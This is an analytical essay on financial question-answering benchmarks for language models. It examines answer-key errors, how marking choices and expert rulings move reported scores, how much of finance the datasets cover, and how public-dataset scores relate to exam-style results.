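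The 32 keys missing from the evidence are calculated figures, such as the average number of days a company takes to pay its suppliers. Tesseract Academy reasonably calls this a characteristic of the benchmark rather than a defect. But it is a problem for the tool, which flags any figure that doesn't appear on the cited page. The tool caught 57% of the wrong answers, but more than half of the answers it flagged were correct. When it searched the whole filing instead, it caught only 3.6% of the wrong answers, because a typical filing contains 1,270 different numbers and a wrong figure usually matches one of them.

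These checks do not establish whether an answer key is correct. Tesseract Academy compared the files with one another and with the PDFs, whereas Tang and colleagues reworked the answers for FinQA and TAT-QA. The rate of label errors therefore remains unknown, and "15 of 51" should not be read as an estimate of it.

There is some reason to expect errors in FinanceBench's answer keys. Islam and colleagues checked samples each week, but their review at the end of the project covered only about 10% of the questions that weren't built from templates. The 7,983 template questions use about 4,600 extracted figures, so one misread figure could make several keys wrong. Islam and colleagues consider the keys high quality overall but concede that some are "valid but still contestable".

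Two projects on checking financial answers automatically also suggest problems with the answer keys. *VeriFin* (2026) selected 67 numerical questions from the public set, leaving out those that require only qualitative interpretation. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same 67 to test a checker that accepts an answer only if it passes a series of financial rules. Four of the answers it accepted, about one in eight, were incorrect according to the benchmark, but all four contained values that appear in the benchmark's own written answers or follow from them. Because a key is written as a sentence or two, it is hard to tell whether these answers should have been marked correct or gave the wrong one of several numbers in the key.

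### How systems scored above 90%

*AgenticRAG*, a research system from Microsoft, lets a model search a collection of 84 filings, open documents and look for particular terms. It scored 92.00% with GPT-5-mini and 91.78% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model judge marked the answers, and people reviewed the results. No whole number of correct answers out of 150 gives Sonnet's score. It would fit an average over three runs (413 of 450) or a single run that left out four questions (134 of 146).

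GPT-5-mini scored 94% when the researchers gave it the page with the evidence, so it missed nine of the 150 questions even without having to search. It can therefore have lost a deserved mark to a wrong answer key on at most nine questions, unless the manual review had already overruled some of the keys. There could be other wrong keys that the model happened to match.

Vectify AI, which builds document-search software, reports a higher score in *Mafin2.5-FinanceBench* (2025), its evaluation repository. Its product Mafin 2.5 scored 98.7% on the full public set, with all the filings in one database. The evaluation code is public. For questions that were ambiguous, had several valid answers or seemed invalid, the company relied on rulings by human experts, which it keeps in a separate folder. The summary doesn't give the number of answers they ruled on or the score before their rulings.

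Those missing numbers matter because the scores differ by so few questions. Mafin 2.5 missed two questions and GPT-5-mini, given the right page, missed nine, so favourable rulings on seven answers would close the gap. Mafin 2.5 also got the same score with GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, which Vectify AI takes as evidence that its method works well whichever model it uses. That may be right, but the rulings could also explain the match. If experts accept most of the disputed answers, there may be very few questions left for either model to fail.

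PageIndex, the search method behind Mafin 2.5, scored lower in an outside test than the 98.7% reported for Mafin 2.5. PageIndex lets a model navigate a document through its table of contents. In *RIT-RAG* (2026), Pulivarthi, Biswal and colleagues, who work mostly at IBM, compared it with their own system and several others. On FinanceBench, their system beat the strongest alternative by 4.6 to 9.3 points. Because scores can't exceed 100%, PageIndex scored at most 95.4% in every comparison and at most 90.7% in at least one. They attribute its weakness to having to choose a single document before reading any of them. The test shows that PageIndex alone doesn't guarantee a score of 98.7%, but it doesn't refute the reported score, because Mafin 2.5 may include improvements that PageIndex lacks.

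Having people judge the answers is a legitimate way to mark FinanceBench. Islam and colleagues accepted valid answers that differed from the key, and Tesseract Academy notes that they sometimes accepted answers with different figures if the overall judgement was right. The problem with Vectify AI's score is that the company arranged for experts to judge its own product's answers. If the experts reviewed only answers already marked wrong, their rulings could raise the score but not lower it.

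Zhu, Huang and colleagues marked much more strictly. Their judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was given only the model's answer and the key. It had to reject answers that gave a different quantity or left out an essential part, although it is hard to know which parts are essential without seeing the question. GPT-5.4 averaged 73.2% over five runs, with a 95% range of 66.9% to 79.3%. GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, scored 19 points higher in *AgenticRAG*. But GPT-5.4 had to search 366 filings instead of 84, with different tools, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the marking.

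Some vendors haven't tested their systems on all of FinanceBench's questions. According to a comparison table published by Vectify AI, Fintool scored 98% on two thirds of the questions, while Quantly scored 94% on all of them. Neither company has published its detailed results. The same table lists ChatGPT with search at 31% and Perplexity at 45%, but these figures come from the website of Fintool, a competitor.

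| System | Score | Questions | Filings to search | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafin 2.5 | 98.7% | 150 | All in one database | Evaluation code and expert rulings |
| Fintool | 98% | 100 | Not stated | Detailed results not public |
| Quantly | 94% | 150 | Not stated | Detailed results not public |
| GPT-5-mini, given the page | 94.0% | 150 | None | Model judge and manual review |
| GPT-5-mini with search tools | 92.0% | 150 | 84 | Model judge and manual review |
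| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 73.2% | 150 | 366 | Model judge that sees only the answer and key |

### The same answers under different rules

This example shows how far these choices can move a score. It uses the earlier system with 138 correct answers, which missed seven of the 50 template questions and five of the other 100. The system's answers are the same in every row.

| Choice | Calculation | Score |
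|---|---|---|
| Count all 150 questions | 138/150 | 92.0% |
| Experts accept ten of the 12 rejected answers | 148/150 | 98.7% |
| Drop those ten questions as invalid | 138/140 | 98.6% |
| Drop nine questions with unusable documents, all of which the system missed | 138/141 | 97.9% |
| Leave out the 50 template questions | 95/100 | 95.0% |
| A script wrongly rejects 15 correct percentages | 123/150 | 82.0% |

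The scores range from 82% to 98.7% even though the system's abilities stay the same. Some rows are extreme cases, since experts would rarely overturn ten of 12 rejections and a system is unlikely to miss every question with an unusable document. But the row about documents does reflect real practice. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* tested only 141 questions because some documents were unusable.

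Fintool's 98% score covers only two thirds of the set, or 98 correct answers out of 100 questions. Vectify AI's table doesn't list the 50 questions Fintool left out. If Fintool had answered 86% of them correctly, its score on the full set would be 94%. The full-set score could be anywhere from 65.3%, if it had missed all 50, to 98.7%, if it had missed none.

Leaderboards omit even the details that the original sources provide. Wizwand's *Question Answering on FinanceBench N=150* ranks Mafin 2.5's 98.7% above GPT-5-mini's 94% and 92% in a single column, without stating who marked the answers. GPT-5-mini's 94% is from the test where it already had the right page. Wizwand also dates every result May 2026, including five that Islam and colleagues published in 2023.

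### Which differences to trust

The improvement since 2023 is real. GPT-4-Turbo answered 19% of the questions correctly when it had to search all the filings, and *AgenticRAG* now reaches about 92%. None of the marking choices above comes close to explaining that difference, and the 2023 markers were lenient. The newer system searched fewer filings, 84 instead of about 360, but GPT-4-Turbo answered only 50% correctly even when it searched only the correct filing.

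*AgenticRAG* marked all its systems in the same way, but GPT-5-mini's 92% and Sonnet 4.5's 91.78% are practically identical. Even the two-point gap between GPT-5-mini with search and GPT-5-mini with the evidence page amounts to only three questions, too few to show that searching made the answers worse.

Mafin 2.5's lead over *AgenticRAG* is ten questions, which is more than chance would normally produce. But expert rulings could account for much or all of that lead, so it gives little reason to prefer either system. A fair comparison would require an independent marker to grade both sets of answers without knowing which system wrote them. For the same reason, GPT-5.4's score of 73.2% is no evidence that it is worse at finance than GPT-5-mini.

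Comparisons within one study are safer if the questions, filings and judge stay the same. For example, Meta-Harness lost 9.8 points in Zhu, Huang and colleagues' test, with a 95% range of 2.7 to 16.9 points lost, so the tuning very probably did harm. Their own method gained 1.3 points over the original harness on the same 45 questions, but the range was −4.9 to 7.6, so the gain could easily be chance. When they added a field to the search results that didn't change the evidence, the scores of all five harnesses fell by 1.8 to 3.6 points. A lead of two or three points on FinanceBench could therefore come from the format of the search results.

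The 10,081 unreleased questions could settle some of these disputes. Testing on them would reduce the margin of error for a score of 92% to about half a percentage point, and mistakes in the answer keys and the marking would then affect the score far more than chance. Islam and colleagues invite developers to contact them about testing on the full dataset.

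## How much of finance the questions cover

How much of finance a dataset covers depends on whether you count formulas, textbook chapters, job tasks or types of document, and a dataset can cover much more of one than another. CodeFinQA, the programming version of FinQA, reportedly involves almost half of the formulas in a large library of financial calculations, but it would be hard to find a question in it whose answer would complete any task on the US government's list for financial analysts.

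### Formulas

Tang and colleagues estimated coverage in the project in which they corrected FinQA and TAT-QA answers. They collected 6,138 articles from Investopedia, an online encyclopedia of financial terms. GPT-4o extracted possible calculations from each article and wrote them as short Python functions, which finance experts checked and corrected. The resulting library has 3,133 functions, including one that calculates what a hedge fund investor keeps after the manager's fees. A dataset's knowledge coverage is the share of these calculations that its questions involve.

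The last two columns of this table convert the published percentages into numbers of functions.

| Dataset | Questions | Knowledge coverage | Functions implied | Functions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 795 | 45.7% | 1,432 | 1.8 |
| CodeTAT-QA | 288 | 14.7% | 459 | 1.6 |
| FinCode | 47 | 15.5% | 484 | 10.3 |
| FinanceMath | 200 | 18.9% | 592 | 3.0 |
| FinanceReasoning | 2,238 | 67.8% | 2,123 | 0.9 |

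The FinCode figure is hard to believe. Its 47 exam questions would have to involve 484 different functions, or about ten each, when a typical exam problem needs two or three formulas. CodeFinQA's figure is also suspiciously high, because most FinQA questions need only one operation. Tang and colleagues don't explain how they matched questions to functions. A loose rule might produce these numbers, for example by counting a question about revenue growth towards every function that calculates some kind of growth. They report that the library involves 1,864 concepts, but using that as the denominator still gives six concepts per FinCode question. None of the totals in their paper reproduces all five percentages exactly.

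CodeFinQA appears to cover three times as much as CodeTAT-QA, but it also has nearly three times as many questions, so the two are about equally broad per question. Both percentages are based only on the test questions, so the full FinQA dataset would probably cover more than 45.7%. There is no figure for FinanceBench.

FinanceReasoning, Tang and colleagues' benchmark, has the highest coverage partly because it contains revised versions of the other four datasets. CodeFinQA alone accounts for 45.7 points, so the 908 new questions can add at most 22 points. The team created these by selecting 1,250 functions from the library, favouring complex calculations and less familiar topics, and having GPT-4o write a problem around each one, so the new questions match the library by design. FinanceReasoning's lead might be smaller if coverage were measured against a library built from another source,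 such as the syllabus of a professional exam.

The measure also gives every formula the same weight. If two of an analyst's ten formulas account for 80% of her calculations, a dataset that tests only those two covers 20% of the formulas but 80% of the calculations. FinQA's many percentage changes may well be common calculations of this kind, in which case 45.7% understates its relevance. But some rare calculations are important, and the measure leaves out knowledge that involves no calculation. The library's 1,864 concepts are less than a third of the number of Investopedia articles, which suggests that most articles contributed nothing.

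There is some evidence that missing formulas matter. Tang and colleagues examined 80 wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1 and found that it used the wrong formula in one of 20 failures on easy questions, six of 20 on medium ones and 14 of 40 on hard ones. By their difficulty measure, which counts the operations, brackets and lines in the solution program, CodeFinQA has six hard questions and CodeTAT-QA has none. A model that often uses the wrong formula on complicated problems would therefore lose few marks on either benchmark.

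Giving GPT-4o relevant functions from the library also raised its accuracy on FinanceReasoning's 238 hard questions from 83.2% to 91.6%. However, about two thirds of those questions were newly generated from the same library, so GPT-4o may have been given the same formulas used to write them.

### Textbook chapters

A simpler way to measure coverage is against a textbook's table of contents. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes FLAME, a system that generates multiple-choice questions from textbooks, chapter by chapter. (The first author is not the Islam who led FinanceBench.) One language model writes the steps of a solution and then a question that requires them, and another model checks the result. FLAME produced 685 questions from a corporate finance textbook and 199 from a book on personal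 financial planning.

To compare these with older benchmarks, they had GPT-5-mini assign each older question to a part of the book and then to a chapter. They measured how evenly the questions were spread with normalised entropy:

−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *N*

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of questions in chapter *i*, and *N* is the number of chapters. The result is 1 if every chapter has the same number of questions and 0 if all the questions come from one chapter.

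| Benchmark | Corporate finance | Personal finance |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 0.997 | 0.961 |
| xFinBench | 0.845 | 0.688 |
| BizBench | 0.613 | 0.742 |
| FinanceMath | 0.601 | 0.674 |

In a book with 20 chapters, a value of 0.61 is equivalent to spreading the questions evenly over about six chapters and ignoring the rest. BizBench includes other tasks besides CodeFinQA and CodeTAT-QA, so its score can't be used to estimate the score for FinQA or TAT-QA.

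FLAME's near-perfect scores have the same weakness as FinanceReasoning's 67.8%. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues generated questions for every chapter and then used those chapters to measure coverage, so a low score would have been surprising. Entropy doesn't reward a dataset for being large, but a test with only one question per chapter would score a perfect 1. An even spread isn't necessarily desirable either, because someone choosing a model to value companies would want far more questions on valuation than on the other chapters.

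### Work activities

A benchmark that tested every chapter of a finance textbook would still leave out most of what people do with that knowledge. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) argues that a benchmark may be named after a profession but sample only a small part of it. The paper proposes describing benchmarks by work activities, which are larger than single tasks but smaller than occupations. It derives 18 such activities from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

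Tasks with the same activity label can still differ greatly. Hua and colleagues give the example of compiling a table of numbers from a set of reports, which could be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit. Their scheme also gives the same label to an analysis that ends in a number and one that ends in a memo for colleagues to review. They therefore also record the materials supplied, the product required and the part of that product that is scored. For FinQA, the material would be one report page, the product would be a number, and the score would depend on whether that number is correct.

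*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), by Hudson of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, assigns 452 benchmarks with published scores to O*NET's 41 general work activities. It then links the activities to 38 areas of banking defined by the industry standard BIAN, such as payments, investment management and regulatory compliance. The benchmarks cover only 24 of the 41 activities. The other 17 are mostly physical or managerial, including negotiating, coaching colleagues and staffing a team.

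Even the 24 covered activities may be tested without any finance questions. Hudson links wholesale trading to a single activity, analysing data or information, which has 87 benchmarks. These include FinQA, school mathematics competitions and general science tests, but not TAT-QA or FinanceBench. A model can therefore receive a rating for wholesale trading without answering any questions about trading.

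FinQA also counts towards three of the four activities that Hudson links to investment management: estimating quantities, judging the qualities of objects, services or people, and making decisions. Calculating the change in a company's revenue is estimating a quantity, but it is a stretch to call it judging quality or making a decision. Hudson presents the mapping as a candidate that still needs validation, and acknowledges that public tests of finance and compliance are scarce.

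Hudson's ratings also give some benchmarks more weight than others:

weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination is the spread of scores among the ten best models released in the past year. "Coverage" is the share of recent models with a published score, not the share of finance tested. Recency is higher if the newest models have been tested on the benchmark. Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the benchmark's weight determines how much the benchmark can change a model's rating.

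The formula multiplies the factors, so one low value makes a benchmark almost irrelevant. In Hudson's example, a test that separates models very well (0.9) but that few recent models have taken (0.2 for coverage and 0.3 for recency) gets a weight of 0.054. This sensibly removes saturated tests, but it also penalises specialist ones, a limitation Hudson acknowledges. A test of compliance work that only a few developers have run would have little effect on a bank's ranking of models for compliance, however relevant its questions are.

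*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares US occupations with 43 benchmarks that test agents, which are models that take actions in an environment such as a web browser. FinQA, TAT-QA and FinanceBench aren't among the 43, so the results don't apply directly to those three. The results do show whether newer and more realistic benchmarks have filled the gaps.

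Wang and colleagues report that the benchmarks cover 56.5% of work domains and 85.4% of skills. The first figure matches 13 of O*NET's 23 job families, so it is not the share of occupations that the benchmarks test. A family seems to count as covered if at least one benchmark task falls within it. One accounting task would therefore cover the whole family of business and financial operations, which also includes budget analysts and many other occupations.

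The benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples are about management. The tasks also rarely involve dealing with other people, though most jobs do.

### A worked example: the financial analyst

O*NET OnLine lists 26 tasks for financial and investment analysts, an occupation that employed 368,500 people in the United States in 2024. The table below compares the three datasets with that list to show roughly how much of one finance job they sample. It is an illustration, not a validated measurement. The table marks a dataset as "part" if its questions require a step that clearly belongs to the task, and it omits the 21 tasks for which no dataset meets this test.

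| Task (shortened) | FinQA | TAT-QA | FinanceBench | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor companies and the economy using reports, news and interviews | Part | Part | Part | Every source except company reports |
| Interpret data on prices, yields, risks and other factors that affect investments | Part | Part | Part | What the data mean for an investment |
| Analyse companies in financial difficulty and recommend remedies | Part | Part | Part | The diagnosis and the remedy |
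| Analyse financial information to forecast business conditions | Part | Part | Part | The forecast |
| Evaluate and compare securities within an industry | – | – | Part | The comparison |

FinQA and TAT-QA each sample part of four tasks. FinanceBench samples part of five, because it also asks for some judgements about a company, such as whether it is capital-intensive. None of them samples a whole task. For example, all three ask for past growth rates, which forecasts often start from, but a forecaster also has to decide whether the growth will continue.

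Most of the other 21 tasks involve clients, deals or decisions. Analysts advise clients on raising money, help set the price of new securities, prepare documents for transactions, recommend investments and train junior colleagues. Some of these tasks don't suit short-answer questions. Others, such as valuing a security, would fit that format easily, and the exam-based datasets already include such problems.

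The result depends heavily on what counts as covering part of a task. A looser rule might include financial modelling, valuation and assessing a client's need for capital, since they all use figures from company reports. That would raise FinanceBench from five tasks to eight, or 31% of the list. Counting only tasks covered in full would give all three datasets zero. Any percentage for job coverage should therefore come with the rule used to match questions to tasks.

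O*NET's list is also an imperfect basis for measuring coverage. It gives no importance ratings for these tasks, so buying investments counts as much as developing client relationships. The tasks overlap, and two of the 26 concern environmentally friendly investments, which probably take up a smaller share of most analysts' time. Accountants, loan officers and insurance underwriters would need separate lists, and a dataset could cover more of some of those lists than of this one.

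A benchmark can begin with a list of tasks instead of mapping old questions to one. Brookings' *Self-building benchmarks* describes a system in which language models write and mark practical exams for tasks in business and finance, management, and computing occupations. The models also specify the materials each task needs, such as data or images, and the tools, such as web search. This could cover activities much better, but users of the exams have to trust a model to decide what each task involves and what counts as a good answer.

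### Documents, markets and languages

The three datasets draw on a narrow range of documents, all in English. An analyst who can read one company's annual report may struggle with an insurer's accounts or a loan agreement.

| | FinQA | TAT-QA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Members of the S&P 500 | Companies behind 182 reports | 40 traded in the United States |
| Years | 1999–2019 | Examples from 2018 and 2019 | 2015–2023 |
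| Documents | Single pages of earnings reports | Tables and nearby text from company reports | About 360 filings, mostly 10-Ks |
| Questions per source | 3 per page | 91 per report | 28 per filing |

The number of questions can make the datasets look broader than they are. TAT-QA has twice as many questions as FinQA, but they come from only 182 reports. If a model misreads the layout of one report, it may get many related questions wrong, so 91 questions about one report provide less evidence than 91 about different reports. FinanceBench has the same problem because it reuses extracted figures in several template questions.

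FinQA covers the widest range of years and probably of companies. Still, its 2,789 pages can represent at most 27% of the roughly 10,500 annual sets of results that S&P 500 companies produced over the 21 years. Because FinQA focuses on large companies in one country, the reports also follow similar conventions. A small family business applying for a bank loan is unlikely to provide accounts that look like these.

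None of the datasets focuses on contracts, loan files, fund documents or the internal accounts that a company's finance staff use. Laws and regulators differ between countries, but these datasets don't test whether a model can identify which rules apply. Hudson finds few widely used benchmarks for compliance reasoning, financial crime investigations or Australian regulation, a serious gap for an Australian bank.

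Spörer's Financial Touchstone includes reports from 22 countries, which shows that wider geographical coverage is possible. But it uses six fixed questions, so the wider range of documents adds few additional financial activities. Benchmark builders with a fixed annotation budget have to choose between adding more kinds of questions and more kinds of documents.

### When a narrow test is enough

A benchmark score can be informative even if the questions cover little of finance. If models that are good at FinQA are also good at valuing companies and writing credit reports, FinQA scores can predict those abilities without testing them. Hudson notes that models' abilities are correlated in practice, and that a model that reasons well in general also tends to reason well in specialist fields. This is the best defence of a narrow benchmark, and it is plausible because reading a table carefully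 and choosing the right figures are useful in almost any financial task.

How far the defence goes depends on the strength of the correlation. Suppose a broad set of finance tasks gives models scores with a standard deviation of σ, and those scores have a correlation of *r* with FinQA scores. Predicting a model's broad score from its FinQA score then leaves a typical error of

σ√(1 − *r*²)

If σ is 10 points and *r* is 0.9, the typical error is 4.4 points. A bank could then use FinQA to distinguish a strong model from one that is 30 points worse on the broad tasks. It is more likely to be choosing between two leading models that are two points apart, and FinQA would not reliably separate those. The correlation is also usually weaker among the leading models than among all models, because their scores vary less. A developer can weaken it further by training a model on FinQA's published questions.

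Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues offer some evidence that one overall score can hide differences between topics. They tested 12 models on a machine learning benchmark built in the same way as their finance ones, and on many topics the models ranked differently than they did overall. But the benchmark has only about 18 questions per textbook chapter, so a model with 70% accuracy has a margin of error of about 21 points on a typical chapter, which is enough for chance alone to reorder many of the models.

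Finding out whether scores on FinQA, TAT-QA and FinanceBench predict scores on other finance tests requires running the same models on all of them. Even a perfect correlation would show only which models are better, not whether any is good enough for the job. FinQA could correctly rank models by the quality of their credit reports even if every report were unusable. Activities that no benchmark measures, such as negotiating with a client, have no scores to correlate with.

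## The same models on public datasets and on professional-style exams

Stanishevskii and colleagues ran the same 31 models on FinQA, ConvFinQA and TAT-QA and on FINESSE-Bench, their own set of harder finance tests. Most of the models score within a few points of one another on the public datasets, but the best and worst are 41 points apart on the exam-style questions. The comparison doesn't include FinanceBench.

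| Group | What it contains | Questions | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | FinQA, ConvFinQA, TAT-QA | 4,303 | 79.7% to 90.7% |
| Exam-like | Three sets modelled on the levels of the CFA exam, one on a certificate in technical analysis, and Russian olympiad problems in economics | 2,255 | 46.6% to 87.8% |
| Trading and technical analysis | Options and futures problems, trading problems, and an introductory certificate in technical analysis | 1,738 | 43.7% to 85.0% |

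Technical analysis means predicting prices from past prices and trading volumes. Each group score weights datasets by their number of questions, so TAT-QA makes up 39% of the public score and the easiest CFA level makes up 47% of the exam score.

### Equal public scores, unequal exam scores

DeepSeek-V3.2, a large general model, scores 85.71% on the public group. Fin-R1, a finance model with only 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), scores 85.69%. The difference is one question out of 4,303. On the exam-like group, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 73.8% and Fin-R1 56.5%, a difference of about 390 questions out of 2,255.

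| Model | Public | Exam-like | Trading | Transfer gap to exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7 | 87.6 | 82.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.9 | 86.0 | 84.2 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.8 | 73.8 | 79.7 | 15.0 |
| GLM-5 | 87.2 | 87.3 | 81.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.7 | 83.8 | 80.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.0 | 79.4 | 74.8 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.9 | 75.1 | 70.2 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.1 | 68.9 | 67.4 | 16.2 |
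| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.7 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 11.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 85.6 | 57.5 | 58.9 | 28.1 |
| Fin-R1 | 85.7 | 56.5 | 52.1 | 29.2 |

The four Qwen3 models make a cleaner comparison because they come from one family and differ mainly in size, from 8 to 235 billion parameters. Their scores on the public datasets differ by less than two points, and the largest model does slightly worse than the two middle ones. Their exam scores rise with each increase in size, by 15 points in total. Someone who chose among them by FinQA and TAT-QA scores alone would reasonably take the cheapest and give up a lot of financial knowledge.

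Some of that rise could come from memorization, since Stanishevskii and colleagues collected their questions from public websites and study materials, and larger models tend to memorize more of their training data. But the largest Qwen3 model also scores 21 points higher than the smallest on the options and futures problems, most of which require a calculation.

Some models with high public scores also do well on the exams. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the best public score and scores only three points lower on the exams, while GLM-5 scores no lower. The two models below 82% on the public datasets, Fino1-8B and GigaChat3-10B, also have the two worst exam scores, which fits the view of these datasets as a minimum standard. Among models scoring around 86% on the public datasets, however, exam scores range from 57% to 87%.

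### Why the public scores bunch together

A question can't distinguish between models if they all answer it correctly or all get it wrong. Stanishevskii and colleagues counted both kinds of question using results from a larger pool of 43 to 58 models. They also counted the questions that between 10% and 90% of models answered correctly, which largely determine the ranking. The last column converts their percentages into numbers of questions.

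| Dataset | All models right | No model right | 10–90% of models right | Questions in that band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 22.4% | 9.3% | 24.2% | 277 of 1,147 |
| ConvFinQA | 34.6% | 3.1% | 18.4% | 274 of 1,488 |
| TAT-QA | 45.7% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 206 of 1,668 |
| CFA-like Level 1 | 13.1% | 0.9% | 57.0% | 609 of 1,069 |
| CFA-like Level 2 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 81.2% | 238 of 293 |
| CFA-like Level 3 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 81.1% | 258 of 318 |

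TAT-QA has nearly six times as many questions as CFA-like Level 2, but fewer that distinguish between models. It is saturated, with 25 of the 31 models scoring at least 92%.

The best score on FinQA is only 82.7%, which seems to leave plenty of room for improvement, but the models still fall within 12 points of one another. All 53 models tested on FinQA missed the same 107 questions, so none could score above 90.7%. Some of these questions may be hard, but others probably have wrong answer keys, given how many Tang and colleagues found in FinQA's programming version.

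### How well public scores predict exam rankings

The published table allows a rough test of the defence that a narrow benchmark can still rank models correctly. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of the same models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. The result is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For all 31 models, the squared differences add up to 1,230.5, which gives 0.75. These calculations are illustrative, and Stanishevskii and colleagues do not report them.

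| Models included | Number | Correlation of public and exam ranks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31 | 0.75 |
| All except GPT-5.4 | 30 | 0.81 |
| Public score of 85% to 88% | 18 | 0.74 |
| Public score of 86.1% to 87.5% | 9 | 0.02 |
| Seven highest public scores | 7 | 0.29 |

Public scores are useful for sorting models of mixed ability. Their correlation with exam scores is still 0.74 within a band three points wide, mainly because that band contains several weak models near its lower end. In the narrower band, exam scores range from 75.1% to 87.3% and have almost no correlation with public scores.

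The correlation of 0.02 is a rough estimate. With nine models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.67, and moving the edges of the band would change the estimate. Each public score also has a margin of error of about a point, so the order of models within a 1.4-point band is partly luck. Still, the table gives little reason to expect a model that scores a point higher on the public group to do better on the exams.

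The exam and trading rankings agree much more closely, at 0.94, than the exam and public rankings do. The exam and trading questions cover different subjects, and more than half of the trading questions require a number or a short answer instead of a choice between options. So the large differences on the exams probably aren't specific to one set of questions. However, the same team built both sets and ran every model, and a poorly configured model would do badly on both.

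### What the transfer gap leaves out

Fin-R1's 29-point gap may reflect harder exams rather than skill that fails to carry over to them. A finance professional who scored 91% on FinQA and 70% on a CFA paper would have a transfer gap of 21 points without having lost any skill between the two tests.

The choice of public dataset can even reverse the sign of the gap. GLM-5's gap is zero against the public datasets as a group, but it scored 75.8% on FinQA and 93.6% on TAT-QA, so its gap would be −11.5 points against FinQA alone and 6.3 against TAT-QA alone. Of the 31 models, 18 scored higher on the exams than on FinQA. Stanishevskii and colleagues emphasise that nearly every model does worse on their tests than on the public ones, but this is in large part because TAT-QA and ConvFinQA have become so easy.

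The raw gap also understates Fin-R1's weakness on CFA-like Level 2, because guessing helps more on the exam-like questions than on FinQA. About 86% of the exam-like questions are multiple choice. *FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that CFA questions have three options. If the CFA-like sets follow that format, a model choosing at random would score 33%, and Fin-R1's 38.9% on Level 2 would be hardly better than chance. On FinQA, a random number would almost never be correct.

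GPT-5.2 marked every answer, including its own. Marking the public datasets required more judgement than marking multiple-choice questions, so lenient marking would raise the public scores and widen the gap between them and the exam scores. This matters much less when comparing two models on the same questions, so the contrast between Fin-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 is better evidence than either model's gap.

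### Scores that may reflect settings

Even comparisons between models are reliable only if each model was tested fairly. GPT-5.4 scored 12 points below the older GPT-5.2 on the exam-like group but only one point below it on the public datasets. Almost all of the exam gap comes from the CFA-like sets, where GPT-5.4 scored 14 to 19 points lower at each level. At Level 1 it scored 73.2%, less than Qwen3-8B. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 on the technical analysis certificate, which is also multiple choice.

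A fault in the settings or in how the newer model's answers were recorded seems more likely than the model having lost its knowledge of the CFA syllabus but kept its knowledge of chart patterns. Stanishevskii and colleagues set reasoning effort to medium for models that allow it, which may not suit all of them equally.

Lin and colleagues' results contain a similar oddity. They tested 17 models on 10,198 multiple-choice questions based on preparation materials for the CFA and for the FRM, a certificate in financial risk management. GPT-5.5 scored 73.9%, well below DeepSeek-R1's 79.8%. It scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on easy questions (90.9% against 96.9%) but higher on hard ones (23.5% against 18.3%). That pattern would be unlikely if GPT-5.5 simply knew less finance. Lin and colleagues mark unreadable or cut-off answers as wrong, which could be part of the explanation.

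DeepSeek-V3.2's exam scores are doubtful too. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 85.8% at Level II and 81.8% on the multiple-choice part of Level III in different mock papers. V3.2 scored 65.9% and 57.9% on the CFA-like versions. The questions differ, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.3% on the same CFA-like Level II questions as V3.2. V3.2 may have run without its extended reasoning. If so, the contrast with Fin-R1 would be larger than the published 17 points, and V3.2's drop from the public datasets to the exams would be mostly an artefact.

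### What specialised training did for Fin-R1

Fin-R1's weakness on exams is easier to trust because other tests also found it. It came last of the 17 models that Lin and colleagues tested, with 51.5%. In *RealFin*, by Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), it scored 54.1% on ordinary CFA-style questions, while five general models scored 74% to 81%. The two papers share several authors, so they aren't fully independent. Dai and colleagues also limited the models they ran themselves to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, which could have cut short a model that reasons at length.

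The model's training, described in *Fin-R1* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), helps explain why. The researchers started with a general model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used DeepSeek-R1 to write worked solutions to finance questions, kept the good ones, and trained the small model to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each question several times and training favours attempts that give correct answers in the required format.

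| Test | Before training | Fin-R1 | Change | Training examples from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 60.0 | 76.0 | +16.0 | 2,948 |
| ConvFinQA | 66.0 | 85.0 | +19.0 | 7,629 |
| Finance-Instruct-500K (finance questions and explanations) | 49.0 | 62.9 | +13.9 | 11,300 |
| TFNS (sentiment of financial tweets) | 68.0 | 71.0 | +3.0 | 2,451 |
| Ant-Finance (Chinese finance knowledge) | 85.0 | 81.0 | −4.0 | 1,548 |

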